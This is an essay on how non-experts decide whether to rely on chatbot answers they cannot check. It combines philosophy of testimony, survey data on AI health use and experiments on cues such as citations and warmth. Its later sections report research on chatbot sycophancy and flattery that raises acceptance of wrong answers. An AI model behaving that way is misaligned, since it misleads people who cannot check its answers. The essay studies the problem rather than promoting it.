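# Non-expert reliance on AI answers and the role of delegated trust

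## Relying on answers one cannot check

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People now ask them about medicines, law, money and elections, and many could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. This raises two separate questions: what these people do with the answers, and what they should do with them.

For example, a woman taking a blood thinner might ask a chatbot whether she can safely start a herbal supplement. Some supplements raise the risk of bleeding in people on these drugs, and others make the drugs less effective at preventing clots. If the chatbot replies that the combination is safe, she cannot tell from the reply whether it is right, because she has no training in pharmacology.

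She has three options. She can check the content by finding the evidence behind the answer and weighing it herself. She can judge the source by cues, which are visible features that people take as signs of reliability, such as a confident tone or a list of citations. Or she can rely on someone else's judgement, perhaps that of a pharmacist who uses the same chatbot and thinks well of it.

She is a non-expert on this question, meaning that she cannot judge from her own knowledge whether the answer is right. The pharmacist is also a non-expert when she asks a chatbot about her lease. Information that reaches someone through an AI system is AI-mediated, even if the pharmacist types in the question and passes on the reply. In that case the pharmacist is an intermediary between the system and the person who relies on its answer. A verifier is an intermediary whose task is to test a system and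 report whether it deserves trust. Delegated trust means relying on an AI answer because one trusts a person or body that uses, checks or vouches for the system.

### Why "check it yourself" is no general answer

Advising the woman to check cannot work as a general rule, because most of what anyone knows rests on evidence that other people hold. The philosopher John Hardwig made this argument in his 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*. Suppose the woman has good reason to believe that her pharmacist has good reason to think the supplement safe. Hardwig held that she then has good reason to think so herself, although she doesn't have the pharmacist's evidence and might not understand it. Anyone who rejects this inference has to say that people hold nearly all their beliefs about medicine or physics irrationally.

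Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's example was a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, because no single physicist had the skills or the time to do all of the work. The pharmacist did not run the trials behind her reference book either. Many readers resist Hardwig's conclusion that thinking for oneself is sometimes less rational than deferring. He reasoned that an untrained person who overrules specialists based on her own reading will probably do worse than if she had trusted them.

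For the woman, a real check would mean finding the relevant studies, asking whether their patients and doses resembled hers, and deciding how much weight a few reports of bleeding deserve. What she will more likely do is open a medical website and see whether it agrees. That is sensible, but she has then compared one source she cannot assess with another. If they conflict she must still choose between them, and 54 per cent of Americans who meet conflicting health information find it at least somewhat difficult to know which to trust, according to Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*

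People may also overrate their ability to check answers. In a May 2026 poll, the health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 56 per cent of American adults were confident they could tell true from false health information when it came from a chatbot, and 80 per cent when it came from a doctor or other provider. Few patients can assess a doctor's knowledge of pharmacology any better than a chatbot's, so the higher figure for doctors probably reflects trust in doctors more than skill at catching their mistakes.

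However, Hardwig's argument does not apply directly to chatbots. In that argument, the woman's belief is justified because someone further along the chain has the evidence and has reported it honestly. People disagree about whether a chatbot can take that person's place, and the answer depends on what trust is.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance means acting or forming a belief based on an answer, whatever one feels about its source. Trust means being ready to rely on a source without checking because one expects it to be competent and honest. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Pritchard (2026) illustrates the difference with a careless tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. A client who knows about the audits has good reason to rely on the adviser but no reason to trust him. Pritchard also discusses a distinction that the philosopher Annette Baier made influential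 in 1986. A person who lets us down may have betrayed our trust, while a device we merely relied on can only disappoint us.

Pritchard argues that, on this account of trust, a chatbot is the wrong kind of thing to trust. An informant who deserves trust must at least present what she believes to be true. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils do well to rely on her lessons, but a pupil who learned that she didn't believe them would feel betrayed. In his view, chatbots fall even further short of the condition than she does, and are more like thermometers than liars, because they understand nothing of what they produce and so cannot believe or disbelieve it. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of testimony. Taking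 someone at her word presupposes that she is knowledgeable and sincere, and a thing without beliefs can be neither.

One could object that chatbots do have beliefs of some kind. Magnus puts the burden of proof on anyone who says so, and Pritchard acknowledges some dissent among researchers about whether such systems understand language. One could also deny that trust requires the trusted party to have beliefs. Magnus reports the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's view that to trust an object is to take an unquestioning attitude towards it. Magnus accepts that people can trust chatbots in this sense but thinks they should not.

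Psychologists mostly take the second way, because they study the attitude of the person who trusts. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) grant that talk of trusting AI may, strictly speaking, be a conceptual mistake, but reply that people plainly do treat AI systems as things to trust. In one preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is good evidence about how people think and speak, but it doesn't refute Pritchard's claim, since he agrees that people extend personal trust to chatbots and thinks they are mistaken to do so.

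Everett and colleagues point out that trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour can each occur without the others. People may fail to trust a system that deserves it, or trust one that doesn't. Some say they trust a system but never use it, while others are influenced by a system they say they trust less. In a cross-cultural preprint, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgements about equally on the advice of either. Asking people in a survey whether they trust a system therefore doesn't measure how much they rely on it.

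The woman deciding whether to take the supplement still needs to know whether this chatbot deserves her trust on this question or, if a chatbot can only be relied on, whether relying on it is reasonable, as with a thermometer. Magnus makes the same point about a claim on an unfamiliar website, which the reader will end up believing or not despite having no relationship with its source. Honesty also matters even if the machine has none, because people build and run it. A company that set its chatbot to favour one brand of supplement without telling her would have betrayed her. This is one reason hidden manipulation, which means deliberately steering a person's beliefs or choices by means kept from their notice, differs from ordinary error.

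Another of Pritchard's arguments, if it succeeded, would also settle the question of reliance. He says that trusting even an object requires safety, meaning that the outcome one counts on could not easily have failed to occur. A parachute with a design flaw might open 99 times in 100 but very nearly fail each time. It is statistically reliable, but nobody should trust it. He holds that generative AI is unsafe in this sense, however often its answers are accurate, and that trusting it therefore cannot give someone knowledge.

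The argument seems stronger about knowledge than about action. Someone already in the air with that parachute should pull the cord. Whether the woman should act on the chatbot's answer depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake could do and what else she could do. If she can phone a pharmacist, relying on the answer unchecked is hard to defend. Not everyone has that option. In a poll from February and March 2026, KFF (2026) found that 19 per cent of those who had used AI for health in the past year gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18 per cent gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment.

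### Calibrated reliance

The aim, then, is calibrated reliance, which means relying on answers that are right and not on those that are wrong. This differs from trusting chatbots more or less overall. If the chatbot answers "yes, it is safe", the woman's case can turn out in four ways.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She relies on it** | Calibrated: she takes the supplement without harm | Overreliance: she takes it and risks a bleed or a clot |
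| **She does not rely on it** | Underreliance: she goes without, or pays for advice she did not need | Calibrated: she avoids the harm |

A person can do well on this table without telling right answers from wrong ones. If a chatbot gets 90 of every 100 such questions right, someone who relies on every answer lands in a calibrated cell 90 times, and someone who rejects every answer does so 10 times. Blanket reliance therefore looks better as systems improve, but people who practise it still accept every remaining error. Calibration in the full sense requires some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, or help from someone who has it.

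The two mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Let *p* be the chance that the answer "safe" is right, *B* the benefit of taking a safe supplement, and *H* the harm of taking an unsafe one. If she must either act on the answer or do without the supplement, relying on it is worthwhile only when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. At *p* = 0.95, she does better to abstain if the harm is more than 19 times as large as the benefit. The harm of a serious bleed is probably more than 19 times as large as the benefit of a modest gain in comfort. If the chatbot had wrongly answered "not safe", overreliance would only have made her miss the supplement's benefit, so a non-expert has reason to require more confidence in a reassuring answer than in a warning before relying on it.

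But she does not know *p*. Magnus doubts that an overall accuracy figure could supply it, since error rates vary by chatbot, topic and the wording of the question, and developers alter the systems between visits. Her own experience may not help either. Ground-truth feedback, which means learning afterwards whether an answer was correct, is scarce in a case like hers. If she takes the supplement and nothing happens, the combination may have been safe or she may have been lucky.

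### Use and stated trust in surveys

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and roughly one in four do so daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The share was a third in 2024, but Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* notes that the earlier survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard of them. Estimates of use for health range from 8 to 34 per cent, largely because the surveys word their questions differently. In a YouGov survey, 8 per cent said they turn to AI first. In October 2025 Pew found that 22 per cent get health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with 85 per cent who get it from health care providers. Gallup found 25 per cent in late 2025 (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*), a result that AP's *Why many Americans are turning to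 AI for health advice* (2026) ties to the past 30 days. NORC found that 27 per cent had used AI for health information at least once, according to Burke-Garcia (2025) in *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information*. NORC's follow-up, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, found the largest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over. KFF found that 32 per cent had used AI for physical or mental health in the past year. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reported 34 per cent, counting anyone who had ever used a chatbot for at least one of eight listed reasons. The clearest evidence of growth is KFF's measure of use at least once a month, which rose from 17 per cent in June 2024 to 29 per cent in May 2026. Far fewer people use chatbots for election information. Pew Research Center's *Few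 Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) put the share at 8 per cent, although 71 per cent of that group use the chatbot to check claims they met elsewhere.

Stated trust also varies with the wording of the question. Gallup's recent users of AI for health split almost evenly: 33 per cent trust the information, 33 per cent neither trust nor distrust it, and 34 per cent distrust it. KFF, which counts "a fair amount" as trust, finds that 69 per cent of those who have used AI for physical health trust it for reliable health information. When Pew Research Center asked users about accuracy instead, 18 per cent called chatbot health information highly accurate, 23 per cent called it not too or not at all accurate, and most chose "somewhat". Trust and use are correlated in both the KFF and Pew results. Only 18 per cent of people who have not used AI for physical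 health trust it in KFF's survey, and in Pew's, 45 per cent of frequent users call the information highly accurate, against 13 per cent of other users. Single surveys like these cannot show whether use increases trust or whether people who already trust chatbots use them more. In Gallup's survey, 14 per cent of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider, but only 4 per cent strongly trusted its accuracy, so most of those who skipped a visit did not strongly trust the advice. People are more willing to accept AI in clinical care if a human checks its work. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), 3 per cent would accept AI making a diagnosis on its own, and 47 per cent would accept it if a human did a final review.

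## Which signs of reliability a non-expert can use

Someone who cannot check an answer can still look for signs that its source is reliable. Suppose the woman taking the blood thinner asks two chatbots about the supplement, and one replies that it is safe while the other tells her to avoid it. She must decide which, if either, to believe.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) set out this problem for a novice judging between human experts who disagree. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or does not trust her opinions enough to settle the dispute, and she must decide before she could train as an expert herself. Hardwig had described such trust as blind. Goldman agreed that she usually lacks the experts' reasons for their beliefs, but pointed out that she may have her own reasons for thinking one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He named five sources of such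 evidence: the arguments the experts offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts (including degrees and licences), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman meant his signs of reliability for judging human experts, and they depend on facts about people that may not hold for a chatbot. For example, a person usually needs years of study to talk well about pharmacology.

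### Arguments

Much of what an expert says is esoteric, Goldman's word for statements whose truth a novice cannot judge. If a chatbot explains that the supplement speeds up the liver's breakdown of the drug, the woman can follow the sentence but cannot tell whether it is true or how much it matters, so the explanation gives her no direct reason to accept the conclusion. She may still have an indirect reason if one expert rebuts every point a rival makes and the rival never does the same, since the most likely explanation may be that the first expert knows more. Goldman considered this a reasonable but inconclusive sign of expertise. He was more wary of quick and smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too.

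Other philosophers think he conceded too much. Grundmann, in his own *Experts*, doubts that skill in argument is any real evidence of expertise, because a quack may argue as well as a genuine expert or better. Counting only good objections and correct replies would solve this, but a novice cannot tell which those are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared debater to outperform a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

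Goldman's sign, which depends on one side running out of replies, is weaker still with chatbots. A person who can answer hard objections about drug interactions has usually studied them, but a chatbot can write just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. If the woman pastes each chatbot's answer into the other and asks for a rebuttal, she will probably get two polished rebuttals.

She can still check whether a page the chatbot cites exists and mentions her drug, and she can repeat the question to see whether the answer changes. An invented reference or a contradiction is a good reason to doubt an answer. Finding neither is a much weaker reason to accept it, since a wrong answer can be consistent and cite real pages. Grundmann similarly points out that signs of dishonesty or bias count against a supposed expert, but that plenty of honest and impartial people know nothing about the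 subject.

### Agreement

She could also ask more chatbots and go with the majority. Whether this helps depends on how their mistakes are related, as Goldman showed with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Let H be the claim that the supplement is safe, and let X and Y be two sources that both assert it. Learning that X asserts H multiplies the odds of H by this ratio, in which the bar means "given that":

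P(X asserts H | H is true) ÷ P(X asserts H | H is false)

Learning that Y asserts H as well multiplies the odds again, by:

P(Y asserts H | X asserts H and H is true) ÷ P(Y asserts H | X asserts H and H is false)

Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y repeats whatever X asserts, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe everything he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 40 per cent of the time, but equally often whether X is right or wrong.

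Suppose the woman initially thinks "safe" and "not safe" are equally likely, and each chatbot answers questions like hers correctly 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right.

| What she has heard | Odds that "safe" is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One chatbot answers "safe" | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two do, and the second always copies the first | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two do, and the second copies the first half the time | 6 to 1 | 86% |
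| Two do, independently | 16 to 1 | 94% |

A chatbot might copy the first answer half the time and otherwise agree with 80 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Overall, it would agree with 90 per cent of correct first answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones. Its agreement would therefore multiply the odds that the first answer is correct by 1.5, whereas an independent chatbot's agreement would multiply them by 4.

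This difference can change what she should do. If a serious bleed would be ten times as bad as the supplement is good, she needs odds better than 10 to 1 that it is safe. Two independent answers would give her those odds, but not if one chatbot copies the other half the time. Copying also makes mistakes harder to catch. When the first chatbot wrongly answers "safe", an independent one contradicts it 80 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for one that copies half the time. A contradiction from an equally reliable chatbot brings her back to even odds, which is a good reason to phone a pharmacist.

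### Shared mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and those of 349 models to about 12,000. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among the 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

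*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure. Models that missed a question in its legal test chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because a user does not know beforehand which model is best. Even so, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given.

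Two chatbots that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the supplement is safe, must give the same answer. The woman therefore needs to know how often they are wrong on the same question, rather than how often their wrong answers match. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, took this into account. Among all the cases in which at least one of two models was wrong, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, then corrected for matches expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average overlap across ten sets of test questions was 0.17 for the pairs of models whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.09 for the least similar pairs, which is above chance but moderate. Pairs whose answers to open-ended questions differed more in meaning shared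 errors about as often as other pairs did, so a user cannot conclude that two chatbots err independently just because their advice tends to sound different.

These tests had fixed correct answers, and the overlap on drug interactions could be larger or smaller, but 94 per cent is probably too optimistic for two chatbots that agree. In some cases the second adds nothing, because separate apps can run on the same underlying model. Barnett gives a parallel example in *Belief Dependence*. One person tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of others tell it from their strut, and each method is right 90 per cent of the time. If the first person judges a chicken female and the millions judge it male, an onlooker who knows all this should consider the two about equally likely. The millions were certain to agree with one another, and Barnett holds that agreement that could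 have been predicted with certainty is worth no more than a single opinion.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects Goldman's principle that an opinion wholly dependent on someone else's adds nothing. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection with the example of people who repeat a weather forecaster's predictions. These people may be good judges of forecasters even if they can't forecast well themselves. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record rely on her, that is evidence that she is reliable, which makes her forecast more credible.

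A small change to the calculation supports Coady. Suppose the woman thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be right 80 per cent of the time on questions like hers or to be no better than a coin toss. After it answers "safe", she is 65 per cent confident that it is right. Suppose also that she has a friend who adopts good chatbots 90 per cent of the time and useless ones 30 per cent of the time, and who believes whatever her chosen chatbot tells her. Learning that this friend relies on the chatbot raises the woman's confidence to about 73 per cent, although the friend knows no pharmacology either. This result is consistent with Goldman's formula, which requires only that the friend be more likely to agree with the chatbot when it is right than when it is wrong. She meets this condition because she chooses chatbots well.

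However, Coady's point gives little reason to trust an answer because chatbots agree on it. Two models that learned from the same texts can repeat the same mistake without either having assessed the other. The point applies to people and organisations that choose a system because they have good evidence about it, so it helps to explain how delegated trust could be reasonable.

### Appraisals and interests

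Degrees and licences are the most familiar appraisals of human experts. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners themselves accept. A chatbot has no licence, but its developer may publish its scores on medical examinations. Such a score means less for a chatbot than for a student, because a student who passes has usually spent years on the subject and the examination samples what she learned. A language model might do well on examination questions and badly on a patient's own description of her case. The woman could judge how far the score applies to her question only if she knew what the test contained and how it resembled her situation. Levy objects to appraisals more generally, because a novice who cannot tell which expert to trust may be no better at telling which judge of experts to trust.

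A non-expert should be especially careful with ratings from another AI system. Kim and colleagues had language models grade other models and found that each tended to overrate models less accurate than itself. When a grader made the same mistake as the model it was grading, it marked the mistake as correct.

Evidence of interests is easier to use. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The company that runs a chatbot earns fees, though the chatbot itself does not. If the woman learned that this company also sold supplements, she would have good reason to discount a reassuring answer, even if she knew no pharmacology. A warning from the same chatbot would deserve more belief, since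 it would go against the company's interest. But this evidence can help her choose between two sources only if their interests differ, and she can't use it if the company has hidden its interest.

### Track record

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of all, but it is hard to see how a novice who cannot judge answers in the expert's field could judge the expert's past answers. His solution is that anyone may later be able to check a statement that only experts could judge when it was made. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only people with special knowledge could say whether this was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone makes many such claims and keeps turning out to be right, other people can recognise, without learning any astronomy,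 that this person must know something they do not.

Similarly, a car owner who cannot say what is wrong with the engine can tell whether it runs after the mechanic has worked on it. Goldman adds that such successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses, because the mechanic had to choose among many possible fixes. A correct yes-or-no answer is weaker evidence, since a coin flip would be right half the time.

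Chatbots suit this test well in one respect, because they answer enormous numbers of questions and users soon find out whether a spreadsheet formula works or a train leaves when the chatbot said it would. But these successes may reveal little about a chatbot's reliability on drug interactions, where mistakes are harder to see. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who recommends new brake pads. If the new pads work, the driver learns that the mechanic can fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. The woman is in the same position if she takes the supplement and does not bleed. Levy also rightly notes that a broken chatbot is easy to spot, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all, but one that gives her a fluent and mistaken answer will look to her as though it is working.

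A novice may be unable to check a record even if it is public in principle. Goldman's example is a juror, who cannot look up during a trial how often each expert witness has been right. Someone with the means could ask a chatbot hundreds of interaction questions with known answers and count its mistakes. The woman would then have a relevant record, but she would be relying on whoever compiled it. How well people learn from the results they do see is a separate question, which experiments can test.

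### Whether using the signs takes expertise

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2011 that lay people can assess experts with the information available to them. On Levy's account of her paper, citizens have a "second-order capacity" to judge who is reliable on questions that they cannot answer themselves. A web search is often enough for them to rank a person's expertise, from an undergraduate degree through a doctorate to active research and major awards. They can also look for agreement among experts, and for signs of dishonesty such as cherry-picking evidence or evading peer review. Anderson thinks people misjudge experts mainly because something has weakened their disposition to use these signs, not because the signs are too hard for them to use.

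Levy accepts that reliable experts tend to show these signs and that people use them, but he argues that both sides of a persistent public dispute usually show them. For example, the campaign against climate science had an ally in a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. The campaign's members dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink, and ruling this out requires knowing the field well enough to judge how much climate scientists ought to rely on one another. Even experts are unreliable on questions outside their own subject, so Levy sees no reason to expect novices to do better. He concludes that the signs only extend trust from sources a person already trusts to new ones, and so help only people who already trust the right sources. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, similarly argues that the public is not equipped to decide between experts who disagree.

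Suppose a chatbot tells the woman the supplement is safe and her pharmacist says it is not. On Anderson's approach, she should believe the pharmacist, because the pharmacist has a licence that anyone can look up and the chatbot has no place on the ladder. Levy could accept this advice but add that it depends on her already trusting the body that issued the licence.

The disagreement matters more for a second patient, who believes that licensing bodies serve the drug companies and gets her advice from a wellness website. The site's contributors hold diplomas from their own institutes, agree with one another and point to the pharmacist's links with industry. She can apply the signs as carefully as the first patient did and still end up taking the supplement. Anderson would have to show where this patient misused the signs. Levy's explanation, that she started from the wrong sources, seems more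 convincing.

His argument is less persuasive as a general reason for pessimism. He concentrates on disputes that skilled opponents keep alive, and many questions people ask chatbots don't involve such disputes. He also reasons that if a sign could settle a dispute, people would usually have used it already. That may be true of long-running controversies, but chatbots are new enough that people could easily be neglecting signs that would help them.

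Levy's objection is strongest when two chatbots disagree and no pharmacist is available. Chatbots have no familiar ranking of qualifications, and interpreting their test scores requires knowledge of the tests. The woman can use public information to choose a pharmacist over a chatbot, but it gives her little basis for choosing between two chatbots.

Grundmann takes a position between Anderson and Levy. He regards agreement among experts as the best sign available, but notes that relying on it is circular for a novice, who must already know who the experts are. He proposes that she treat members of the scientific community as experts in a minimal sense, because science admits people by training and tests their views through open competition. He adds that she should stop doing so if she learns, perhaps from journalists, that a field no longer works properly. This approach helps her with pharmacologists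 but not with general-purpose chatbots, because no profession admits and expels them.

### Chatbots as testifiers and authorities

Some philosophers think a source's word deserves some belief even before anyone checks for these signs. Goldman discusses Tyler Burge's principle that people may accept what others present as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it. Whether this default trust extends to chatbots depends on what justifies it. Richard Foley, who also defends default trust, bases it partly on the similarity between other people and oneself, which is a poor reason to trust a machine. Pritchard and Magnus, who deny that chatbots have beliefs, would also resist extending default trust to them. If a chatbot's answer is evidence only in the way a thermometer reading is, a non-expert needs some reason to think the chatbot is accurate.

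Even if chatbots did qualify, the principle would give the same initial credit to two that disagree. Learning more about a source can also cancel that credit. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. It seems reasonable to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. The woman can recognise without any expertise that a chatbot with no information about her dose, blood tests or other medicines is in a similar position on part of her question, however much pharmacology its training texts contained.

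Treating a source as an epistemic authority goes further. Grundmann defines it as deferring to the source on everything within a subject, whatever other reasons one has. He thinks this is justified once one has identified an expert, meaning someone who has more evidence than most people, is better at reasoning from it and is competent enough as a result. His account is about people, but one of his examples fits chatbots well. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew, a famous mathematician, immediately answers any question that Max passes on. Max's answers are nearly always right, but he is not an expert because he cannot do the mathematics. A chatbot that only repeated pharmacology texts would resemble Max, while one that could work out a drug interaction nobody had described would be closer to an expert. Grundmann does not require understanding, since he counts the mathematician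 Ramanujan as an expert even though Ramanujan reached correct results without proofs.

The woman needs to be able to tell where the chatbot's competence ends more than she needs to know whether it is more like Max or Andrew. If she knew that Max always consulted Andrew, Max's answers would serve her as well as Andrew's. But nobody is an expert on everything, as Grundmann says, and a chatbot answers questions on almost any subject in much the same tone. Lackey's view of experts, which Grundmann mentions as a rival to his own, therefore suits chatbots better. Lackey regards experts as advisers, whose word is strong evidence that a person weighs along with her other reasons. If the woman's gums have been bleeding all week, she has a reason for caution that the chatbot's answer may not take into account. If she treated the chatbot as an authority, she would have to set that reason aside.

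## What people actually go by, and whether experience corrects them

Philosophers ask which signs of reliability a non-expert could reasonably use. In experiments with chatbots, many of the signs people do use are features of the answer itself: how much it explains, how it sounds, whether it has citations and whether it fits what the reader already believed.

A cue can improve calibration by making people more likely to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. It can also make them more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of every 100 questions right, and a friendly tone raises the share of answers people accept from 60 to 80 per cent, for right and wrong answers alike. People then accept 18 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones. This helps them overall, but they are no better at spotting mistakes. If the chatbot were right only 30 times in 100, the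 same tone would lead them to accept 6 more right answers and 14 more wrong ones. Only an experiment that varies whether the answers are right can separate the two effects.

### Explanations, length and citations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Participants relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes a similar result from a 2024 experiment by Si and others. People who checked claims with ChatGPT's help were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and about as accurate overall, but they did worse when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. This may be because, as with Goldman's esoteric statements, an explanation that readers cannot assess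 still makes the answer look better supported.

Length has a similar effect. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. Readers who saw the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them even more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

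Citations also raise trust, even when they have nothing to do with the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own in March 2024 and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. The replies carried no citation, one or five. Some participants got links that a search engine had returned for the reply, while others got random links left over from earlier participants' questions. Participants trusted replies with relevant links most, replies with random links less, and replies without links least. Five citations didn't raise trust more than one did.

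The random links lost their advantage when people inspected them. Replies with inspected random links averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for replies with no citations, a difference that could easily be chance. However, Ding and colleagues measured how citations affect trust and did not vary whether the replies were right, so their experiment cannot show whether citations help people catch mistakes.

### Warmth and agreement

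A chatbot's friendliness is no evidence of its accuracy. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions that chatbots often get wrong, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants saw a neutral chatbot, while others saw a warm one that gave essentially the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep talking.

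Yazan and colleagues found that a warm chatbot manner roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). It nearly doubled the odds for right answers too, but that result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). They conclude that warmth nudges people towards a chatbot's mistakes. However, the two effects are nearly the same size, so the fact that only one is significant is no evidence that warmth works differently on right and wrong answers. Across all the answers together, the effect was smaller and not significant. If warmth has a real effect here, it probably makes people accept more answers of both kinds. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining their decisions, so few of them would have known to correct for it.

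Agreement is a more tempting cue because it can be informative. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2021 study in which Pescetelli and Yeung found that people who get no feedback put more trust in advisers who confidently agree with them. Agreement is a useful cue for someone who knows the subject. If she is right about 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions, an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time and errs independently of her will agree with her on 74 per cent of them, while an adviser who tosses a coin will agree on 50 per cent. But if her own answers are no better than a coin toss, both advisers will agree with her half the time, so she can't use agreement to tell which is better, even though this is when she most needs advice.

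Chatbots also tend to side with their users regardless of the facts, which researchers call sycophancy. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies more highly and trusted the model more. Personal conflicts seldom have an answer that a researcher can mark as correct, so these experiments show that agreement raises trust but not how often it leads people to accept factual errors.

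Jones and colleagues found a related pattern in conversations where a language model argued for right or wrong answers to factual questions. The odds that a user would be persuaded were about 2.5 times as high when the model's first message included flattery. The study didn't randomly assign the flattery, so something else that accompanied it may have made those users easier to persuade. Still, if the woman asks, "This supplement is fine with my blood thinner, isn't it?", a sycophantic chatbot may say yes only because she suggested that answer.

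### Cues that separate right answers from wrong ones

Some features of an answer help people catch mistakes. In Sunnie Kim's experiment, participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the model supplied sources. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, so contradictions are unusually useful to non-experts.

The experiments on sources and citations measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Ding and colleagues recorded how much people trusted answers whose links they mostly ignored, while Sunnie Kim and colleagues recorded what people did with answers that were sometimes wrong. A link can expose a mistake if someone reads the page and finds that it does not support the answer, but it only makes the answer look better to someone who never opens it.

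Stated confidence can also help readers if it reflects the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues reworded a model's explanations to match its internal confidence, using more doubtful language where that confidence was lower. Readers' confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gain depended on the researchers having matched the words to the probabilities, and the woman cannot tell from the phrase "I am fairly sure" whether a developer has done the same.

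Knowing about chatbots may also protect people from their errors. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who reported more familiarity with chatbots and AI terms were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly less accurate when it was right. They did not check other sources more often, so they may have judged what they read more carefully. Participants with more general trust in chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was right but less accurate when it was wrong.

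### How often people check

Many people say they check what chatbots tell them. After the six questions, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. In their written replies, 33 of the 199 said they always checked and another 115 said they checked under certain conditions, about three-quarters in all.

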